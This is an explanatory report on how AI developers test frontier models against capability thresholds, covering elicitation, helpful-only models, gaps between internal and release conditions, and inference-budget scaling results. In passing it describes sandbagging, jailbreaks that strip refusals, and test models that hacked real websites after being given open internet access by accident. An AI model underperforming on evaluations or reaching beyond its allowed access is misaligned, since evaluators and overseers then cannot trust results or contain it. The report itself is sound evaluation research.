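# Testing AI models against capability thresholds under the conditions developers use internally

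## What does it mean to test a model against a capability threshold?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In a published policy called a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them.

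A framework works by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues describe the logic as "if-then", meaning that if a model reaches a threshold, protections strong enough for that level must be in place. In their view, a developer that cannot provide those protections should commit to pausing.

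Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research, which Anthropic for now tests only in AI research. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold, which covers non-novel weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress to run at twice its normal pace, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing behind a model by nine, a year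 at twice the pace would bring two years' progress and multiply it by about 81.

This weapons threshold and the research threshold concern different users. A would-be poisoner is an outsider who gets access to the model as a customer or by stealing it. The developer that built a model is the organisation best placed to speed up AI research with it.

### From a score to a decision

Developers can only test for either threshold indirectly, by measuring something related and inferring from the results whether a model has reached it. They cannot ask volunteers to release a pathogen, and a test lasting a few days cannot show whether a whole company's research has doubled its pace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of current practice, describes how developers test indirectly.

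For biological weapons, specialists first identify the steps that would stop a novice, which might include skilled laboratory work. The developer then tests the model on those steps, for instance with questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and compares the results with those of human experts. If a novice working with the model stays well below expert level, the developer can take this as evidence that the step would still stop a novice. If the model passes the tests for every step the specialists identified, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or run a more expensive trial, in which one group of novices works through a harmless substitute for the whole process with the model's help and a control group does so without it. Weaker models may not need any of this, because a model that consistently scores below one already judged safe can be judged safe too.

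In tests for automated research, the model might have to write an efficient algorithm or complete a research engineering task with a measurable result. The developer compares its solutions with those of human experts.

A threshold determination is the developer's formal decision that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment behind it. A test score is evidence for the determination but is rarely enough on its own. Developers may keep a safety margin, a distance between the measured score and the threshold that allows for ability the test missed. It is hard to know how wide the margin should be. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" mentioned in its policy, because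 its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. On a saturated test, models score so high that the test no longer shows differences between them. A developer can then no longer point to a low score as proof of safety, and has to rely on judgement instead. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, likewise found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

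### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which is what testers do to draw out the model's ability. Elicitation has several components that a tester can vary separately.

Prompting, the wording of the request, takes the least effort. A tester can include worked examples or ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic admitted in the same October 2024 review that some of its tests had lacked step-by-step prompting or "best-of-N", which means generating several answers and keeping the best. It judged that there was little risk it had seriously underestimated its models.

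Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model itself, training it briefly on examples of the kind of task being tested. It is a strong method, but it can miss part of what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do a task better by some inhuman strategy than by imitating the human demonstrations it is trained on.

A language model on its own only returns text. The scaffold is the software around it that lets it act in steps, keep notes, call tools or direct other copies of itself. On an AI research task, a scaffold might run an experiment the model proposes, return the result and prompt the model for a revision, then repeat the cycle. Tools are the resources the scaffold can use, such as a web search, a program that executes code or a cluster of chips for training another model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a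 model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones.

The inference budget is the amount of computing allowed for a task, which testers count in dollars, attempts, or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than a word). A larger budget allows longer reasoning, more tries, or more copies working in parallel. Run length is how long the model may work without a person stepping in. Budget and run length often grow together, but they are separate settings. A hundred copies can use up a large budget in an afternoon, while a long run can involve little work on the task itself. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and took it through Apple's review process. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which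 only $25 went on development. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

The remaining setting is whether the safeguards are on. Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters on top. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the test records a failure, even though the model may be able to answer it. Testers avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with any request. The Frontier Model Forum supports this choice on the grounds that even people with few resources can often remove refusals through jailbreaks (prompts crafted to defeat safeguards) or a little fine-tuning. A test with safeguards on measures how much the product helps someone who doesn't try to bypass them.

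How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the developer is worried about. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their own money and skills. This standard fits the biological threshold well. For automated AI research, there may be no adversary, and the realistic user is the developer, with its own engineers and computers.

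### Why a test gives a lower bound

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do on that kind of task, because completing a task shows that the model can do it, while a failure might have been a success with a better prompt or another hour. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions, so that others know what was left untried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits the elicitation conditions is a claim about one test configuration.

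Models often fail tasks for mundane reasons. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that could have done a task but were stopped by a CAPTCHA, a limit on the number of requests, or a fragile button on a web page. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds ambiguous wording, chance variation in the model's output, and grading software that misreads a correct answer. A pattern of failures across similar tasks is therefore a better basis for diagnosis than one wrong answer. Even a consistent pattern may result from a clumsy scaffold that all the tasks share. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to distinguish between faults that anyone could fix, limits that only some adversaries could overcome, and real barriers.

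Scores can also overstate how capable a model is in practice. As Kapoor and colleagues note, a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Test questions also leak into training data. A model can therefore do well on a biology exam but be of little use in a laboratory. The score is a lower bound only on the model's ability at the tasks tested, and inferring real-world danger from it is a separate step that can overestimate or underestimate the danger. A single success also doesn't establish reliability, since a model that can solve a problem may do so only once in a hundred tries.

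More effort by evaluators raises the lower bound on a model's capability but does not establish an upper bound. The hardest case is a model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that behavioural tests give no upper bound unless the AI model being tested cooperates, because a sufficiently discerning model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Pushing such a model harder does not help; only a more discerning evaluator can. Better test conditions help when a model underperforms unintentionally, as with the CAPTCHAs, tight budgets and missing tools.

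### The conditions gap and the model gap

If a model's score depends on the test conditions, it matters whether those conditions match the developer's own use or its customers'. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The term can also cover a developer's own use of a model that customers have too, and this wider sense is more useful for comparing conditions. Internal conditions are the scaffold, inference budget, run length, tools and safeguard settings a developer has when it uses a model itself, and release conditions are the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that systems built on the same underlying model can carry quite different risks inside and outside the company because of what surrounds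 the model.

The conditions gap is the difference in the same model's measured ability between internal and release conditions. Suppose a customer gives a research problem to a model already on sale, using the ordinary product with a spending cap and a standard set of tools. An engineer at the developer gives the same problem to many copies of that model, lets them work for days on the company's own cluster, and gives them access to the company's code and old experiment records. The engineer gets further, even though the model is the same.

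The model gap is the difference in performance between a developer's best internal model and its best released model when both are given the same problem, scaffold and budget. This gap arises routinely because a developer's staff use a finished, better-performing model while customers still have the old one. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

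In practice the two gaps arrive together, and a little notation helps to pull them apart. Write S(m, c) for the score of model m under conditions c. Let N be the newest internal model and R the best released one. The developer's whole advantage over its customers is then:

S(N, internal) − S(R, release) = [S(N, internal) − S(N, release)] + [S(N, release) − S(R, release)]

The left bracket is the conditions gap, measured on the new model, and the right bracket is the model gap, measured under release conditions. Comparing a developer's private results with the public product gives only the sum of the two gaps, not the size of each. Each gap's share of the sum can also change from model to model, since a newer model may make better use of a large budget than an older one.

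Helpful-only models are hard to classify because their extra training makes them slightly different from the original models. It makes most sense to treat each one as the original model with its safeguards off, since that training is meant to remove refusals.

Confusing the model gap with the conditions gap leads to the wrong remedy. A new model needs a new test, ideally before staff begin to rely on it, because more testing of the released model won't show what its successor can do. Stronger conditions call for a different test of the same model. A developer that tested every new model before any internal use would close the model gap, but the conditions gap would remain if it ran each test with a plain scaffold and a small budget.

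The gap between test conditions and internal use can also widen without a new model. If engineers build a better scaffold in June, a threshold determination made in January may no longer hold, even though the model is the same. A framework that requires new tests only for new models would miss this. The Frontier Model Forum recognises that outside users keep finding better techniques after a release, and suggests that developers treat test results as valid for a limited time. The same reasoning applies inside the company, where the people improving the scaffold often work alongside those who built the model.

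The remaining measurement question is how much more the same model can do under internal conditions than under release conditions. The remaining policy question is whether its performance under internal conditions should decide whether it has crossed a threshold. A large gap would not answer the policy question for every threshold, because the novice with a biology degree will never have the developer's cluster, whereas the developer's own researchers use it every day.

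## How do the conditions inside developers differ from those customers get?

Developers publish little about what their staff have that customers lack, which makes the conditions gap hard to measure. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their comparison of internal and external systems "speculative". They found no public evidence about the resources and permissions that developers give to the models they run internally. Kwon and Casper had more evidence in January 2026, but they too mostly describe what an internal system can or might have. Anthropic published a detailed risk report in August 2026, and METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company preparing the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The two documents confirm several of the earlier guesses, but only for Anthropic.

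### Safeguards

The use of helpful-only models is the best-documented difference. According to Kwon and Casper, frontier developers often use them for research and development. Stix and colleagues say it is ordinary industry practice to experiment on helpful-only models and on base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Developers keep both kinds from the public to prevent misuse.

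Neither paper shows that developers give their staff helpful-only models for everyday work. Teams that test for dangerous abilities need such models, but an engineer repairing a data pipeline does not. Stix and colleagues suspect that internal safeguards are weaker in general, because safeguards often make a model less capable and making an internal tool safe does less for a developer's reputation. This argument about incentives is plausible, but they had no observations to test it against.

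Safeguard settings also differ between customers. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as configurations of a single model in their system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. The two could therefore score very differently on a biology test even though the underlying model is the same. Their scores on a test of AI research should be much closer, unless the safeguards block harmless requests by mistake. Filters can also be off for outsiders who work for a developer, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

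### Private code and the power to run experiments

Kwon and Casper write that an internal system, unlike any customer's, may have permission to read the developer's private code and change experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems. Staff may also be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or change its tools. Customers reach the model through an interface that meters and logs their use and limits what they may change.

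The most concrete example given of code access is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which staff can connect to the company's own codebase. Customers can connect it to their own codebases but not to Anthropic's, which includes the programs that train its models and the records of earlier experiments. This difference hardly matters for most commercial work, but it could matter a great deal for AI research, since a model that can look up which ideas have already failed will waste fewer attempts.

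Anthropic has since confirmed that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company merges into its production codebases, according to The Next Web's account of the August report. Kwon and Casper had already cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of internal code. A model can hardly write most of a codebase without access to it, so these figures show that Anthropic's models have access to its code. They are much weaker evidence that the company uses its models under different conditions from its customers, because a software company using an ordinary subscription could reach the same share.

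The Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) describes METR's interviews with eleven of Anthropic's technical researchers in late September. One researcher said that Claude at first completed lines of code and wrote throwaway scripts, that later a researcher would watch one copy of Claude build a whole feature, and that researchers now direct large groups of agents that run experiments in parallel. Another said that the time from having an idea to getting an experiment to run had fallen by 80%.

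The most important training runs are still partly an exception. AI had not taken over the design of core model training, although several interviewees saw early signs of Claude contributing to it without help. Stix and colleagues raised the more alarming possibility that an internal system might have permission to alter its own weights, training or oversight, or those of its successors. No public evidence shows that any developer routinely allows this. Anthropic did disclose one episode in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the August report by the blogger thezvi, lists the episode among the company's admitted mistakes, so it is poor evidence of normal practice.

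### Many agents, larger budgets, longer runs

Kwon and Casper also expected developers to combine models internally, with one system deciding which others to call on and people supervising only lightly. Some of METR's interviewees described roughly this kind of work. Anthropic had offered staff rewards for handing their wilder ideas to agents, and researchers would give ten ideas at once to an internal agent system to see which produced a result. It is still unknown how many agents typically work on one idea or how often a person steps in.

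In the largest published example, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. If every agent worked for the whole period, the search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of work for a single agent. But it is weak evidence about how long individual runs lasted, because a coordinating program could have given each agent a series of short jobs, and people may have intervened along the way. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

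As outlined, that search doesn't require a developer's private systems. If the agents ran on a released model, a customer with enough money and a high enough limit on simultaneous requests could have attempted the same thing. If they ran on an internal model, the result reflects differences in both the conditions and the model, and a customer could have copied the method but not the whole search. The number of agents alone doesn't show which kind of model they ran on.

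Staff probably have larger budgets than customers, but this is mostly an inference from the fact that a developer owns or rents its computers and doesn't pay retail prices for its own model. Computing is scarce inside developers too. One of METR's interviewees said that ideas and computing power now limited the work, and that writing code no longer did. When a researcher uses chip time to run agents, the company can't use that time for training or sell it to a customer.

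The only published token counts come from tests. 新智元 reports that Model 4, an unreleased Anthropic model that finished training in the autumn of 2026, took in an average of 2.5 million tokens per benchmark task and wrote a little over 70,000. When it worked as a coding agent, it took in 10 million per task and wrote 94,000. The input is much larger than the output because a scaffold usually resends the record of the model's work so far at each step. These counts are large compared with those of a chat conversation, but a researcher's own project could use far more or far less.

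Kwon and Casper describe another difference, which applies to every setting. Customers build products on a released model and want it to stay the same, which pushes developers towards numbered versions and scheduled releases. Inside the company there is no such pressure, so engineers can keep fine-tuning a model and connecting it to new systems.

### Model 2

The August report also disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic has no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic considers it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and noticeably better at many internal tasks. The improvement is smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. A second unreleased model, Model 1, is about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic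 does not expect to use it widely even internally.

Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, according to The Next Web. Staff were therefore using a stronger but less tested model than the one on sale. Anthropic still had to judge whether Model 2 met its threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

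Two measurements in the August report suggest quite different leads for Model 2. On Anthropic's general index of ability, it leads Mythos 5 by only about 1.5 points, with wide error bars. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. The lead of 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 is large for a model that the company calls only somewhat more capable.

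One possible explanation, which thezvi favours, is that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and spent little effort on the general skills that would raise its index score. Differences of a few points on this test may reflect chance or the details of training, since Mythos 5 scored 4.5 percentage points below Mythos Preview, an older model of similar general ability. But Model 2 is 8 percentage points ahead of even Mythos Preview. If the result holds up, a general index understates the model gap on the work that the research threshold concerns.

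### Turning the model gap into months

The general index, the AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the original, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls the company's version an "internal fork". Todd thinks this version probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. If so, a score on one index can't be converted directly into a score on the other.

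With a single score, people can track models over time even as the useful tests change. But a point has no meaning of its own, so nobody can say what a model with 175 points can do that one with 170 cannot. The simplest way to interpret a difference is to convert it into the time Anthropic's models usually take to gain that many points.

METR's assessment charts Anthropic's released models and its internal snapshots, which are versions of a model saved during or after training. METR places each snapshot at "the date most Anthropic employees could use them". Jacob Brinton used the chart to calculate the difference between the best internal and the best public model on each day in *If it's not safe for the public*, an essay arguing that developers should use only released models for their own research. The average difference from late February to late September 2026 was about 5 points, or 5.4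 if the calculation allows for the period when customers had lost access to Fable 5.

According to 新智元, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. If the faster rate held throughout Brinton's period, 5 points represent about two months of progress (5 ÷ 29 of a year). At the older rate, they would represent about four months. The table applies both rates to each published comparison.

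| Comparison | Lead in AECI points | Months at 29 points a year | Months at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 over Mythos 5, July 2026 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Model 4 over Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Brinton's average, late February to late September 2026 | 5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Brinton's average, allowing for the loss of Fable 5 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

The third column is the better guide to 2026, but the growth rate is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, so 5 points could take anywhere from about six to eleven weeks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times the old rate when METR includes models from other developers. At that rate, 5 points would take nearly three months.

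Model 2's small lead is consistent with the larger average because the model gap changes abruptly with each new model. Brinton's period begins with an early version of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic, which did not offer a model of that class for general use until June. Model 2 followed soon after that release, when the gap was small. By the autumn, Model 4 had restored a lead of about 4 points, scoring 178.6 against 174.5 for Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring released model in 新智元's comparison.

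The estimate could be off in either direction. It dates snapshots from when most employees had access, so the smaller teams that built the model probably had a longer lead. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. Model 4 scored above 50% on all fifteen that it took. When METR removed three with faulty or unusually hard questions, Model 4's index score rose by 1.1 points, nearly as much as Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not predict performance on messier research well.

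A lead of two months' progress is also different from a two-month delay in release. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A developer that held back its best model for six months while improving at Anthropic's recent pace would open a gap of 14 or 15 points. Anthropic's average lead in 2026 was modest by comparison. That lead reflects only the difference between models, because the index compares them in Anthropic's own test set-up and leaves out any advantage its researchers get from private code or a thousand agents.

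### How much of this can customers match?

The difference in conditions is probably small for much ordinary work, because developers' staff often use the products their company sells. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on the automatic monitoring of Claude Code use inside the company, so staff evidently used the tool regularly. If an Anthropic engineer and a customer run the same released model in Claude Code on comparable projects, the scaffold gives neither much of an advantage.

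Customers can also go beyond the standard product. A company using a model through its programming interface can write its own scaffold, connect its own tools and pay for as many tokens as its contract allows. Outsiders can arrange long runs too, as Kapoor and colleagues did when their agent took an iPhone app through Apple's review. A wealthy customer with a specialised engineering team may well have a better scaffold for its own field than anyone at the developer. "Release conditions" therefore range from a free chat account to a large company's agent system, and the size of the conditions gap depends on which of these is used for comparison.

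Tests before release may also give a model more capability than customers get. Many use helpful-only models, and ten million input tokens for one coding task is generous. Sometimes a test is more permissive than its designers intended. According to thezvi, Anthropic found 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation accidentally had open internet access, and in three incidents a model hacked real websites. A developer can therefore overestimate how restricted its test was, in addition to underestimating what its staff can do.

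These points apply most strongly to the ordinary scaffold, where the commercial and internal products may be nearly identical. They apply less to private training code, experiment records and the ability to start a training run on the developer's cluster, which customers can't buy. These resources are also the most useful for automating a frontier developer's research. The difference in conditions could therefore be negligible when a model works on a customer's software project and substantial when it helps develop the next Claude. However, a model that already has enough context may gain little from more records, and nobody has published a test of the same model with and without them.

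### What developers have not published

METR came closer to measuring internal conditions than any earlier outside group, but Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also kept most of the evidence that METR considered most informative out of the public version, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

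No developer has published how many of its staff use helpful-only models for everyday work, how many agents usually share a project, or how long those agents run before a person checks on them. The most important missing figure is the usual internal token budget per task. An average would help, but the upper end matters more, since a few projects that use very large numbers of tokens could account for much of what a model contributes to research. A developer could report the median number of tokens per research task and the amount used by the top 1% without revealing what the projects were about.

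## How much more can a model do with a larger inference budget?

The inference budget is the easiest of the internal settings to study, because testers can change only the token limit and keep the model and scaffold the same. Several groups did this in 2026, especially the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Their results range from almost no gain on medical questions to a sevenfold increase in the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete.

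### Ways to spend more computing

A model can use a larger budget on a single attempt by reasoning for longer or taking more steps. Long runs eventually fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Testers get around this limit with compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier steps and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. The run can then continue, but the model loses any detail the summary left out.

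A model can also try the task again. Within one run, the scaffold may let it submit an answer and then revise it or take a different approach. The tester can also start several independent attempts at once and select one of the results. Researchers call using the budget for one long run "serial" and dividing it among separate runs "parallel". In a long run, the model can use what it has already worked out, but it may also spend hours building on an early mistake. A fresh attempt starts without that mistake but has to redo the useful work too.

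### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 50, this comes to 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A tester who makes one attempt will almost always record a failure on a task that a user making fifty attempts will probably solve. Each extra attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so reaching 95% takes 149 attempts.

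*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to cost. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. Almost any criminal group could afford that, so a 2% success rate is less reassuring than it looks in a table of test results.

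The budget for each attempt affects both the cost and the success rate. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular plotted cost per success on difficult hacking tasks. The cost fell at first as attempts got longer, because very short attempts hardly ever succeed. Past a certain length it rose again, which fits their expectation that extra steps eventually go into runs where the model has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker trying to save money would stop near the cheapest length, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to allow longer attempts.

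The formula is correct only if the attempts are independent and p is the success rate on the particular task. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that it gives an upper bound when attempts are correlated or when p is an average over tasks of varying difficulty. For example, a model that has a 4% chance per attempt of solving each task in one half of a test, and no chance in the other half, has an average success rate of 2%. After fifty attempts at each task, it will have solved about 87% of the first half and none of the second, which is 44% overall, compared with the 64% the formula gives. More attempts can't raise its score above 50%, because it never solves the tasks in the second half.

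Gains from repeated attempts are slower on real tests because the tasks vary in difficulty. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts at any one problem, but averaged across problems it shrinks only as a power law, which is much slower. The hardest problems slow the average improvement. A developer that puts a benchmark's average score into the formula will therefore overestimate what repeated attempts can achieve, and should estimate p for each task instead.

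### Knowing which attempt succeeded

The formula counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but somebody still has to find the right one. A hacker can do this easily by running each exploit and seeing whether it gives access to the target machine. A novice with fifty versions of a laboratory protocol would have to carry out the experiments to learn whether any of them works.

Without a reliable way to check answers, the usual method is to take the most common one. Bay and Yearick show that extra attempts stop helping this method because, on a task where the model's most common answer is wrong, they make that answer more likely to win the vote. They find that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts, while the chance that at least one attempt is right keeps rising.

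Extra computing can lower a model's score if the final answer is poorly selected. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost models on 100 programming tasks each. With one answer per task, the models got 419 of the 500 right. When each model wrote three programs per task and chose the one it judged best, the total fell to 376. Choosing the program that passed most of the public examples supplied with the task gave 453 correct answers from the same sets of programs.

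Much of the loss occurred because the model acting as judge often returned no usable choice, which the software recorded as a failure. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in those cases, the total rose from 376 to 437 at no extra cost. If a developer raises the budget in a capability test and sees no improvement, the cause may therefore be a fault in its own selection step.

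### Hacking tasks

The clearest evidence that small budgets lead evaluators to underestimate models comes from cybersecurity, where success is easy to recognise. In AISI and Irregular's March 2026 study, each organisation tested models released by the end of November 2025 on part of its private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained relatively little from the larger budgets, but newer ones kept improving and could make use of 10 to 50 times the budget evaluators typically allowed.

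Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, though AISI warned that the samples were too small for precise rates and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. To illustrate the danger, AISI suggested that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If each doubling between those two points added the same amount, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 18 percentage points and a twofold increase about 5. How much the budget adds to the conditions gap would then depend on the ratio between the developer's token budget and its customers', rather than on the absolute amount.

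However, customers could afford these budgets. An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A test with a limit of 2 million tokens would therefore understate what both paying customers and the developer's staff could do. At this level, the shortfall is mostly between the test and ordinary use. A conditions gap between staff and customers appears only at budgets that customers can't or won't pay for, such as thousands of long runs on one problem.

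AISI later tested larger budgets, and *More compute, more capability* reports that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens. It also describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated networks with a limit of 100 million tokens, the model's performance was still improving at the limit.

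An early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulated network, Cooling Tower, with the same budget of 100 million tokens. A later version completed it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The token limit had not changed, so the new ability came from differences between the two versions of the model.

AISI also measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model completes four times out of five. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI's cyber collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than twelve, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The increase itself is much more certain than its exact size. For one recent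 model whose horizon stayed well within the range of the tasks, it rose about sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

A token limit affects long tasks most. Across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing this pattern with a model doing better on the same task because it has more tokens. A rising average score can reflect either. In both cases, the test with the smaller budget missed some capability relevant to the threshold, but the effect of task length is easier to predict. If the dangerous task would take a person several weeks, a limit of a few million tokens makes failure almost certain.

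### Mathematics, software and medicine

AISI researchers then applied the same method outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports new runs of six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, along with earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks. The study covers twelve models in total, but none of the seven benchmarks included all of them.

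The researchers made three changes to the usual set-up. They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks, used compaction whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right, while in the rest it received only an acknowledgement. They then used the same runs to estimate how the model would have done if they had split the same total budget among ten separate attempts.

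The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench gain from a larger budget, which is in points on that test's own scale. The three gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tokens per run, from usual to largest | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
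| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rose most with larger budgets, but the uncertainty in both averages is nearly as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks barely changed, but evaluators already run those benchmarks with large budgets. *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two findings are consistent because software tests miss a good deal of a model's capability at 1 million tokens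 but little at 10 million or more.

On HealthBench, scores depended heavily on how models used their tokens. Scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but dividing the budget among ten runs added 28 points. That gain is less useful than it looks, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the ten runs produced a good answer. Models also tended to find a good answer and then replace it with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would get worse results than the table shows.

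Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't. The 9-point gain is the better guide to work on unsolved questions, where nobody can tell the user which of a dozen answers is correct. The 25-point gain applies to tasks with an outside check, such as code that either runs or fails.

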